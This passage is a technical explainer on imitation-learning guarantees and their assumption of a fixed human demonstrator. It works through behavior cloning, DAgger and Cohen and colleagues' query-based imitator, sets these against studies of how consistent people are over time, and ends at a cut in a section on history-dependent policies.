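# Imitation guarantees when the human demonstrator changes or reacts to the AI

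## What does an imitation guarantee promise, and what does it hold fixed?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying someone who can already do the task. Engineers use it when showing the task is easier than writing rules for it. An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network from Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the late 1980s to steer a vehicle from images. It drove across North America, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018). Language models also fit this description. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's training text as a set of demonstrations of human behavior.

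An imitation guarantee is a theorem about a system that learns to imitate a person. Given conditions on the person, the data and the learning method, it bounds how differently things can go when the system acts in the person's place. The bounds vary a good deal in what they measure, but all of those below use a single unchanging symbol for the person.

### The terms

Suppose a software company wants a system that emails potential clients as one of its sales representatives would, an example from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The representative is the *demonstrator* (also called the expert, supervisor, teacher or mentor), and the system is the *imitator*. At each step, one of them picks an action (the next email) in some situation (the message that has just come in).

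A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When a client asks for a discount, the demonstrator's policy might be to refuse with probability 0.9 and agree with probability 0.1. Two clients who send the same request can get different replies even though she hasn't changed. The *history* is everything that she and her clients have done and written so far. It can serve as the situation when the latest message alone doesn't give enough information.

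The imitator searches for the demonstrator's policy in a set of candidates, written $\Pi$, such as all the policies that one neural network can express. *Realizability* is the assumption that this set contains the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen and colleagues describe it as the condition that the imitator "can conceive of the demonstrator". According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), theorists typically make this assumption and express their guarantees in terms of the complexity of the policy class.

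*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of a chosen comparison policy. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares the imitator with the demonstrator, so the regret is $J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of following the policy $\pi$, $\pi^\star$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the imitator's. Online learning theory usually compares the learner with the best single policy in $\Pi$, picked in hindsight. Low regret can therefore mean that the imitator is nearly as good as the demonstrator, or that it is nearly as good as the best copy of the demonstrator in $\Pi$. Without realizability, these two standards can differ greatly.

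The last term is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the demonstrator refuses discounts with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.5. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$ is about 0.51, and $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is about 0.37. The order matters most for things the demonstrator never does. If she never shows one client another's prices, and the imitator does so once in a thousand emails, the first divergence is infinite and the second is about 0.001. Cohen and colleagues bound the first, stricter divergence. If that bound is finite, the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

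### Copying from recorded demonstrations

The simplest method is behavior cloning. The company hands over $n$ finished email threads, each at most $H$ steps long, and the imitator picks the candidate policy that makes her recorded replies most probable:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)}$$

Here $x_h^i$ is the situation at step $h$ of thread $i$ and $a_h^i$ is what she did in it. Foster and colleagues prove that if her policy is deterministic (one certain action per situation) and lies in a finite $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

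$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward that one thread can bring. Say a thread earns 1 if the client buys and 0 otherwise, $\Pi$ has a million candidates, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the company has 10,000 threads. The right-hand side comes to 0.014, so the imitator's rate of sales is at most 1.4 percentage points below hers. For a demonstrator who acts at random, as most people partly do, the bound in general shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

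The theorem represents the person as a single policy, $\pi^\star$. All $n$ threads come from executing that policy, which makes them independent draws from one distribution over threads. Standard results on maximum likelihood then show that the imitator's distribution approaches that one. If she changed her habits after thread 5,000, the records come from two distributions, and it is no longer clear which policy's reward belongs on the left-hand side. Osa and colleagues remark that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single demonstrator, and that with several, someone has to decide whom to copy or how to combine them. A person who has changed presents much the same problem as two demonstrators, except that nobody has marked which threads belong to which.

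### Labels for the situations that the imitator reaches

Recorded threads show only the situations she gets into. An imitator that sends one clumsy email may end up in a kind of conversation she never had, where it has nothing to copy. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns from a driver's records that the previous action almost always predicts the next one, so after braking once by mistake, it keeps braking.

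*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). In the usual version, the demonstrator acts in the first round and the imitator trains on the resulting data. In each later round, the imitator acts, the demonstrator labels every situation it reached with what she would have done there, and the imitator retrains on all the data collected so far. After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that did best on a validation test.

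Two bounds show the gain. Let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode, and let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the imitator picks a different action from hers. If $\epsilon$ is the rate in situations that *she* reaches, the imitator's expected total cost satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+T^2\epsilon$$

and if it is the rate in situations that the *imitator* reaches,

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+uT\epsilon$$

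where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if she takes over straight afterwards. (Ross and colleagues count costs, where Foster and colleagues count rewards.) With 20 emails to a thread, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a cost of 1 for each email that she would not have written, so that $u$ is at most 1, the first expression allows 4 wrong emails per thread on average and the second 0.2.

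Theorists have since argued over how much of this gap is real. Foster and colleagues show that behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss above avoids the quadratic term when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and that under realizability, without further assumptions, labels on the imitator's own situations bring no general improvement. Sriraman and colleagues find a gap again once the demonstrator makes errors. Their learner sees only a noisy version of the policy it wants to match,

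$$\pi^\star_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^\star+\eta\,\nu$$

in which a share $\eta$ of the actions comes from a noise distribution $\nu$. Once $\eta$ exceeds roughly one over the length of the episode, the number of recorded threads that the imitator needs grows exponentially with that length. With labels on its own threads the growth is only polynomial. Practitioners still use both methods, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, treats them side by side.

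Throughout this line of work, the demonstrator is a single fixed policy, $\pi^\star$. In DAgger, the imitator's policy $\hat\pi_i$ is indexed by round, but the demonstrator's is not, and her labels from every round are pooled as answers to the same question. *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning* (Yan, Boots and Cheng, 2020) makes this assumption explicit. It explains why such methods learn faster in practice than older theory predicts, partly by noting that the demonstrator "is fixed across different rounds", which stabilizes learning. The model of Sriraman and colleagues allows the demonstrator to make errors, but the error parameters $\eta$ and $\nu$ do not change from one thread to the next.

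Most of the experiments behind these bounds cannot test whether a human demonstrator changes, because their demonstrator is a program. Foster and colleagues copy policies trained with reinforcement learning, and Ross and colleagues copy a planning algorithm that plays Super Mario Bros. The main exception is a kart-racing game in which Ross and colleagues used a human driver. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track, while plain behavior cloning did not improve with more laps. But the whole run was 20 laps of about 1,000 data points each, at five steering decisions a second. That is a little over an hour of driving, which gave the driver little time to change how they drove.

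### One run that never resets

Both kinds of theorem so far assume that there are many threads or many rounds, that each starts afresh, and that an error in one does no harm to the next. Cohen and colleagues object that much of life is not like this. In their example of the sales representative, a relationship with a real client "cannot be rebooted", and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will want.

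Their imitator therefore learns during a single run, without a separate training phase. It starts with a *prior weight* on each candidate policy, which is the probability it gives that candidate before seeing any data, and shifts weight towards the candidates that predict her replies well. At each step it uses only the few candidates with the most weight, and gives each possible email the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Because the candidates disagree, these probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator makes a *query*, where it lets her choose and learns from what she does. Cohen and colleagues prove, under realizability, that queries become rare and that events improbable under her policy stay improbable under the imitator's.

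The demonstrator is written as $\pi^d$, a function of the entire history. Unlike the weights on the candidates, $\pi^d$ has no time index, so her replies from the first week and the third year both count as evidence about the same function.

### Three senses of "stationary"

Authors in this field often call policies "stationary", meaning unchanging over time, but they use the word in different ways. It helps to give three uses separate names.

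The textbook sense of stationary is *stationary within an episode*. Osa and colleagues define a stationary policy as one that depends only on the current state, not on the time step. For example, steering right when the car is about to leave the road on the left is a sound rule throughout a race. Few of the theorems require the demonstrator to be stationary in this sense. Foster and colleagues let the demonstrator follow a separate rule $\pi^\star_h$ for each step $h$. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and the rules for different steps are not linked, the term $\log|\Pi|$ in their bound grows by a factor of $H$, so the imitator needs about $H$ times as many threads.

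A demonstrator is *stationary across episodes* if they follow the same policy in every episode, even if that policy varies from step to step. The bounds of Foster, Ross, Yan, Sriraman and their colleagues all require this. Most people are not stationary in this sense over a long enough period.

A policy is *stationary over histories* if one fixed function maps whole histories to action probabilities. Cohen and colleagues need only this kind of stationarity, and they note that such a policy may "qualitatively change over time".

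The representative's policy can easily be fixed in the last sense but not in the textbook sense. Suppose that when a client asks for a better price, she agrees with probability 0.05 on the first and second requests and with probability 0.6 from the third one on. The third email may be word for word the same as the first, so her policy changes mid-thread if it is a rule about the latest message. If it is a rule about the whole thread so far, it stays the same, because the number of earlier requests always determines the probability in the same way. She would seem inconsistent to an observer who sees only single messages, but quite predictable to one who has the whole thread.

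| What she does | Within an episode (one thread) | Across episodes | Over histories (all her emails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to one request in ten, at random, always | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Gives in at the third request, with every client | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Agrees at the first request after two clients have left over price | Holds | Fails | Holds, if the history contains the lost clients |
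| Agrees more often after her manager phones about a new commission plan | Holds, unless the call comes in mid-thread | Fails | Unclear: the emails do not record the call |

In the last row, even the weakest sense becomes harder to meet, because the same emails can now precede a refusal under the old plan and a discount under the new one. A rule that takes only emails as its input can at best average over the two plans until her later replies show which one applies.

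### Why safety arguments lean on the fixed person

None of these theorems requires the demonstrator to be good. Foster and colleagues stress that $\pi^\star$ is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal. Such a guarantee transfers a property from the person to the copy, but evidence that the person has the property must come from elsewhere, usually from her record.

How much of the demonstrator's safety transfers to the imitator depends on the bound. The result of Foster and colleagues holds for any reward within the range $R$, so one can set the reward to 1 for every thread in which no client's confidential data leaks and to 0 for the others. With the invented numbers from before, the imitator's chance of a leak is then at most 0.014 above hers. Over 10,000 new threads, that allows up to 140 leaks on average where she would have had none. Cohen and colleagues criticize earlier work with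 bounded losses for ignoring that people keep truly disastrous events extremely improbable, often for good reasons. Their own theorem is meant to address this case by bounding an event's probability under the imitator in terms of its probability under $\pi^d$.

Both kinds of bound support the same argument for trusting the imitator. In eight years the demonstrator has never sent one client's data to another, and the theorem keeps the imitator close to her policy, so the imitator is unlikely to do it either. This works only if her policy over those eight years, her policy when she wrote the training emails, and the theorem's $\pi^\star$ are the same. The *referent* of a guarantee is the person, or the version of a person, with whom it compares the imitator, and the training data determine the referent. Suppose the company trains the system on her emails from one hectic month under the new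 commission plan, when she had begun to cut corners. An imitator that copies that month faithfully satisfies the bound, but the eight years before it are poor evidence of what the imitator will do.

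## How much do people change, and how can change be told from randomness?

The bounds above cover a demonstrator who acts at random, as long as her probability of taking each action in a given situation stays fixed. A change in those probabilities is called *drift*. The obvious way to look for drift is to give a person the same situation twice and see whether she does the same thing. Researchers have done this with survey respondents, data labelers, and volunteers choosing which patient should get a kidney. People contradict themselves quite often in these tests, but much of this inconsistency isn't drift.

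### What a retest measures

Suppose the sales representative refuses a certain discount request with probability 0.8, independently each time. The probability that she refuses and then agrees, or agrees and then refuses, is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so two of her replies differ 32% of the time even though her policy never changes. For any refusal probability $p$ the rate is $2p(1-p)$, which Jenke and King (2026) also derive for survey answers in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*.

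Now let her refuse with probability $p$ in one session and $q$ in a later one. Two replies from different sessions differ with probability

$$B=p(1-q)+q(1-p)$$

Two replies from the same session differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, which on average is

$$W=p(1-p)+q(1-q)$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$B-W=p^2+q^2-2pq=(p-q)^2$$

Drift is hard to see because the disagreement it adds is the square of the change in probability. If her probability of refusing falls from 0.8 to 0.6, she gives discounts twice as often as before, and her manager would surely notice. Yet disagreement within sessions is 32% before the change and 48% after, an average of 40%, while disagreement between sessions is 44%. The drift adds only 4 percentage points. A colleague whose probability of refusing stays at 0.67 also contradicts herself 44% of the time.

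A retest with one answer per session measures only $B$, but this still limits how large the drift can be, because $B$ is never smaller than the distance between $p$ and $q$. If she contradicts herself in 1% of cases, her probability of refusing has moved by at most one percentage point. If she does so in 44% of cases, it may have moved by anything from 0 to 44 points, so a rate that high doesn't show whether she has changed.

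To estimate $W$ as well, the experimenter has to repeat the question within each session. One person would have to answer it about 80 times per session to give an 80% chance of detecting the move from 0.8 to 0.6 at the 5% significance level, and she would notice the repetition long before that. Researchers therefore pool many people and questions. $B-W$ then estimates the average squared shift, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel.

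Jenke and King list three conditions that a retest has to meet: nothing relevant has changed between the two questions, respondents don't remember the first one, and those who drop out are no more or less consistent than those who stay. A short gap makes the first condition more likely to hold but the second less likely. If people remember and repeat what they said ten minutes ago, $W$ comes out too low, and the data appear to show drift where there is none.

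Even a sound estimate of $B-W$ doesn't show whether a difference comes from a bad day or a lasting change. To find out, the experimenter needs several sessions separated by different lengths of time.

| What happens to the person | Disagreement between sessions, compared with within them | As the gap between sessions grows |
|---|---|---|
| Her probabilities stay fixed | Equal | Stays equal |
| Her mood differs from day to day | Higher | Stays about the same |
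| Her habits shift steadily | Higher | Keeps rising |
| A new commission plan changes her habits once | Higher only for sessions on either side of the change | Depends on whether the gap spans the change |
| She tires in the course of every session | Lower | Stays the same |

As the last row shows, a person who changes in the same way every morning can look more consistent from day to day than within a day. This happens because two answers from one session often include one given when fresh and one given when tired, while many pairs from different sessions were both given when fresh or both when tired.

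### Contradictions minutes, days and weeks apart

Jenke and King come closest to measuring $W$ directly. In 53 surveys, they asked people to choose between two options, typically two invented candidates with a list of attributes, and repeated the identical question a few questions later. On average, 23.0% switched their answer. Almost nothing can have happened to them in between, and memory does not seem to have interfered, since none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier series of surveys with the same design mentioned a repeated question.

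They also used a panel from 1948, in which people reported their choice of candidate twice, a month apart. Because some respondents dropped out, the share who switched could be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The midpoint, 22%, is almost the same as the figure for a gap of a few minutes, as one would expect if a month added almost no drift. But the people and the questions were different, and the interval is wide enough to allow ten extra points of disagreement, which by the identity above would mean a typical shift of about 0.3 in the probabilities.

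Jenke and King argue that most of this instability is randomness inherent in human behavior. To test this, they removed respondents' uncertainty about their own preferences by telling them only that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one, then asked them to vote for four offices. Someone who wants the better candidate should pick A every time, but 45% did not. Across eight versions of the experiment, about half of the respondents mixed their choices. This is good evidence that people randomize even when nothing about them has changed, at least when little is at stake. People with more at stake, such as a sales representative who could lose a commission, may randomize less.

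*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly asked volunteers which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its studies, 52 participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled. People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy comparisons, and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested ones. Assuming each person's answers were independent, and allowing for variation between participants, two answers from the same person to a contested question would disagree roughly 17% to 20% of the time, which is close to the survey figure. For the easy questions the rate is at most about 2%, so those preferences could have drifted very little.

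How stable a person's choices are thus depends heavily on the situation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy her because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls reveal the most about where she draws the line. The wavering doesn't seem to come from carelessness, since on all three contested comparisons people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one of them).

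Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. As a baseline, they fitted models to the choices that a simple rule they had written made on the same questions, and these models agreed on 88.6% of pairs. They take the nine-point gap between real people and the baseline as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the rule always gives the same answer to the same question. A person who answered with some randomness but whose probabilities stayed fixed would also fall below the baseline, because each session's model would be fitted to a different set of chance answers. A better comparison would be with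 a simulated person who is as random as the participants but never changes.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment on a larger scale, analyzing 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On the six repeated comparisons, participants departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average. The retest rate would be higher, because someone who departs from her usual choice 20% of the time contradicts an earlier answer 32% of the time. The true departure rates may also be higher than reported. Of the 1,410 people who started, most came back too seldom or failed an attention check, and if the less consistent ones were more likely to leave, the remaining group was more consistent than the full group.

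The gaps between sessions varied, so these data can be used to look for drift. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, and this trend was stronger than chance would produce. Fixed probabilities can't produce such a trend, so some people probably did change within two weeks. But the trend is weak (rank correlation −0.12), and the longest gaps all involve the early sessions, so it could also come from people settling into an unfamiliar task at the start and then staying the same.

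Two other results from Keswani and colleagues look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. Among the 153 least consistent participants, the total shift in the weights given to each feature of a patient had a correlation of 0.74 with session number. But this total is a sum of squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow. With 60 answers per session, random errors in the estimated weights would make it grow even for a person who never changed. In three of four tests on the same group, a model trained on one session made more errors the longer ago it had been trained. In one of those three, the model was trained on the fourth session and could be tested only on the fifth, so the rise in errors must have happened within a single session, where boredom could cause it as easily as a change of mind.

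In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had language models answer questions as each of them would. To learn what score a good copy should reach, they had the participants answer everything except the interview again two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants repeated their answers 79.5% of the time. The best simulation that had not trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 72.8% of their original answers. Scores on a personality test barely changed between the two rounds (a correlation of 0.95). In economic games with real money, a person's choices in the two rounds differed by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an error of 0.28 from predicting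 the average choice for everyone.

Self-agreement, or how often a person repeats her earlier answer, is the right benchmark for an imitator, but a predictor can score higher. Someone who picks A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise agrees with her earlier answer 68% of the time, and so does a perfect copy that draws from the same probabilities. A program that always answers A agrees with her 80% of the time, even though it gets her policy wrong by never picking B. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an imitator has learned how a person varies.

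Park and colleagues retested participants after two weeks, which was meant to be too short for attitudes to change. With only one retest, they couldn't check that from their own data, so they compared their results with the survey's own panels, which questioned people again after two years. On 108 of 131 shared questions, their participants were more consistent over two weeks than the panel members were over two years. Steady drift would produce that pattern, though the samples differ.

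People who label data for machine learning are demonstrators too, since a classifier copies their decisions. The strongest evidence of stability comes from *Correction as Annotation* (2026), in which a single annotator corrected grammatical analyses of medieval Latin documents. The documents are full of stock formulas, so the same words recurred weeks or months later. Without any record of the earlier decisions, the annotator chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached each word to the same other word every time, so any drift affected less than 1% of these decisions. The paper describes the figures as an upper bound on stability, because stability is easiest to achieve in formulas, and the work followed a fixed international scheme that left little to judgment.

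The evidence for change is less clear when labeling takes more judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of language model responses and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, which may be only noise. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) covers several time lags, but it measures agreement between different annotators of the same tweet. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.98 when they all labeled the tweet within a minute, and 0.33 lower when more than a day separated them. The drop could reflect drift, but the long gaps fell mostly in the later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, and those who labeled a tweet within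 a minute of each other may have sat together and talked.

### Practice and fatigue

The effect of practice is plainest in robot teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely, often to record demonstrations for it. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), pairs of operators controlled a humanoid robot over four blocks of attempts. On a harder task, the flip-over, the median time for a finished attempt went from 81 seconds in the first block to 60, 65 and then 39, and had not levelled off by the end. On an easier task, the flipback, the median went from 30 to 22 seconds, but the analysis detected no trend. The same people in the same session were therefore drifting on one task and roughly stationary on the other.

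This drift would still be hard to spot from a few demonstrations, because it appears only in the averages. Times for attempts in the same block typically differed by a factor of about 1.5, while a whole block of practice on the flip-over cut them by about a quarter.

Engineers often try to keep the learning phase out of their data. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), twelve students practiced each way of controlling a robot until they felt confident, and only then recorded demonstrations. They needed less practice when they moved the robot's arm by hand than when they steered it remotely. Such a warm-up keeps the period of fastest improvement out of the data, but the operators decide when they have practiced enough, and people can feel confident well before they stop improving.

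In methods like DAgger, where the imitator acts and the demonstrator corrects it, the demonstrator gets practice while the imitator learns. In *I3L* (2026), three operators each supervised a robot learning to hang up mugs and took over when it went wrong. Over three rounds of 25 episodes each, the cumulative share of intervention fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. *I3L* attributes the fall to improvements in the robot's policy, which probably explain most of it. But the operators had also had 75 episodes of practice, and a person who has come to trust a robot may wait longer before stepping in. Each of these changes would lower the share in much the same way.

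For labeling, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) is designed to measure the effect of practice. Annotators mark techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after the main body of work. This shows how several weeks of the job change a person's labels better than retesting new volunteers could. Comparing the two rounds measures only $B$, however, and the identity above also requires repeats within each round.

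Annotators speed up at the start of a session and tire later. In laboratory tests of a labeling tool, *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after about an hour. To account for both effects, *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) treats each annotator's first 25 labels separately from the next 25 and leaves out the rest. Speed alone is a poor guide to how an annotator has changed, because practiced and bored annotators both label quickly.

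These changes don't necessarily violate the weakest assumption, that one fixed function maps whole histories to actions. If an annotator always grows careless after an hour, the time she has worked is part of the history, and an imitator that sees that time can learn the pattern. An imitator that sees only the text in front of her will copy a mixture of her fresh and tired behavior.

### Second thoughts

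People also change because they reconsider, and a copy should follow this kind of change. In the kidney data of Keswani and colleagues, about half of the participants answered the repeated questions fairly consistently, and these people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what matters to them, or they may have grown tired of weighing eight features and kept only the most important one. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which, and they doubt that any amount of data on choices alone would reveal the reason for an individual.

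Economists face the same difficulty. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes two common sources of inconsistent choice. A person's preferences can depend on circumstances, and she can make errors in reporting a stable preference. Neither is necessarily drift in the sense used here. Errors at a constant rate are part of her policy, so an imitator will copy them. Preferences that depend on circumstances are a problem for the imitator only if it can't observe those circumstances.

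Response times might help distinguish change from randomness. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that noisy choices can reveal a person's preferences without any assumption about the form of the noise, provided that her response times meet a simple condition. Their theorem doesn't cover changes of mind, but it suggests a test. If two options are nearly tied for her, she should choose slowly whichever she picks, whereas if she has changed her mind, she should choose quickly in both sessions but pick different options. The slow, unusual answers that Boerstler and colleagues recorded fit a near tie better than a change of mind.

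Evidence on change over years comes from panel surveys rather than laboratories. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* compares the view that people keep updating their beliefs with the view that they have settled dispositions and their answers fluctuate around them. Across 183 questions from General Social Survey panels between 2006 and 2014, the settled view fits somewhat better, although the pattern is complex. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that such findings come from short panels. Panels that follow people for much longer show changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions.

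The number of waves also limits what a panel can settle. According to Stanley Feldman's *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1989), three waves don't provide enough information to test how well rival explanations of unstable answers fit. Most retests are over within two weeks, but the representative in the running example has an eight-year record, and in that time she might marry, change managers or lose her largest client. So the evidence is thinnest for the period that matters most to her company.

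## If a policy may depend on the whole history, does the guarantee still assume a fixed person?

The sales representative may answer some emails differently after a change of manager. The theorems of Cohen and colleagues allow for some change of this kind, because their demonstrator follows one fixed function of the whole history, and the function's output can change as the history grows. How much change in a person this covers depends on how the imitator learns the function.

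### One step of the imitator

The imitator starts with a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, which may be infinite but must be countable, so its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each candidate $\pi$ has a positive prior weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights add up to 1. For example, Cohen and colleagues suggest using all computer programs that compute a policy in linear time, with weights proportional to $2^{-\text{program length}}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

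At step $t$, the imitator first reweights the candidates by how well they predicted the demonstrator. Write $Q_t$ for the set of queries before step $t$, $h_{<k}$ for the history before step $k$, and $Z_t$ for the constant that makes the new weights add up to 1. The new weight is

$$w_t(\pi)=\frac{1}{Z_t}\,w(\pi)\prod_{k\in Q_t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})$$

The product includes only the steps where the imitator queried the demonstrator. Actions the imitator chose itself are not evidence about her, so the weights do not change while it acts alone.

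It then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a *top set*. A candidate belongs to the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the engineers choose. It takes each action with the lowest probability found in the top set:

$$\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})=\min_{\pi\in\text{top set}}\pi(a\mid h_{<t})$$

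and queries with the probability that is left over:

$$\theta(h_{<t})=1-\sum_a \pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})$$

Suppose a client asks for a discount and three candidates remain. The first refuses with probability 0.9 and has weight 0.7, the second refuses with probability 0.6 and has weight 0.2999, and the third refuses with probability 0.2 and has weight 0.0001. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the third candidate is excluded. The imitator then refuses with probability 0.6, agrees with probability 0.1, and passes the email to the representative with probability 0.3. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.00001 would include the third candidate and raise the probability of a query to 0.7.

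### Theorems 1 to 3

All three theorems assume realizability, so the demonstrator's policy $\pi^d$ is in $\Pi$. They use one bound, with $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of possible actions:

$$S=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right)$$

Theorem 1 limits the queries. If one adds up the cubes of the query probabilities over an endless run, the expected total is at most $S$:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta(h_{<t})^3\right]\le S$$

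The imitator may go on querying forever, but less and less often. On average, the query probability $\theta$ can be 0.1 or more on at most $1{,}000\,S$ steps. This limit depends on the cube of $\theta$ because a standard argument bounds the sum of the squared disagreements among the top candidates on the data used to test them, and the imitator sees such data only with probability $\theta$, which adds a third factor of $\theta$.

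Theorem 2 concerns the danger that the true policy drops out of the top set. The probability that it stays in at every step is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}$$

Whatever the demonstrator does, the inverse of the weight on the true policy does not rise in expectation. It starts at $1/w(\pi^d)$, so the probability that it ever exceeds $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w(\pi^d)$. If it never does, the true policy keeps a weight of at least $\alpha$, which is enough to stay in the top set. Engineers therefore need an $\alpha$ well below $w(\pi^d)$, but they don't know $\pi^d$, so they have to guess its weight. Cohen and colleagues offer no general advice on how to do this.

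Theorem 3 makes the system an imitator in the ordinary sense. Let $E$ be the event that the true policy always stays in the top set. For $\alpha<w(\pi^d)$,

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_{a}\big|\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})-\pi^d(a\mid h_{<t})\big|\Big)^3\,\middle|\,E\right]\le\frac{S}{1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)}$$

The guarantee follows from Theorem 1. If the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, the minimum probability that policies in the set give an action never exceeds her own. The total shortfall across actions is then the probability of a query, so when queries become rare, the imitator must be close to her. Two further theorems turn this into bounds on how events unfold, provided that neither she nor her clients react to who chose an action.

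### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an invented travel agency. The demonstrator looks after three clients. When one of them wants a restaurant, she sends her coworkers yes-or-no answers on four requirements, which are many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic room. She says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client. A candidate policy sets all 12 probabilities, so there are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ candidates. Client 1 asks for a restaurant at a quarter of the steps, clients 2 and 3 at a sixteenth each, and at the other steps the demonstrator has nothing to do. A client quits when the restaurants fit some other list of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own.

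With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator queried the demonstrator 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, with a spread of about 53 over 20 runs. No client quit in any run. The clients make about 12,300 requests in that time, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4% of them.

The number of queries is close to a rough estimate. To remove a wrong candidate, the evidence against it has to reach a factor of about $10^{14}$, or 46.5 doublings. When the true probability is 1/3 and the candidate assigns 2/3, each answer adds a third of a doubling on average, so removal takes about 140 answers per client. Three clients need about 420, plus some extra because all four requirements have to be settled for each.

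The imitator is very cautious during a run. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading candidate gave a particular combination for client 2 a probability of 0.22, but another candidate in the top set gave it only 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11. The weights that Cohen and colleagues print for that step imply that the imitator would still have passed about 63% of client 2's requests to the demonstrator.

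Here, if the candidates start with equal weights, Theorem 2 bounds the probability that the true policy ever leaves the top set at $5\times10^{-9}$. Theorem 1 gives no useful bound, because $S$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, while the sum the theorem limits can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would remove it.

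### One function can describe a changing person

The representative's behavior over a whole career, together with her clients' replies, has some probability distribution. The chain rule of probability splits any such distribution into one factor per event:

$$P(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_T,o_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid h_{<t})\;P(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$$

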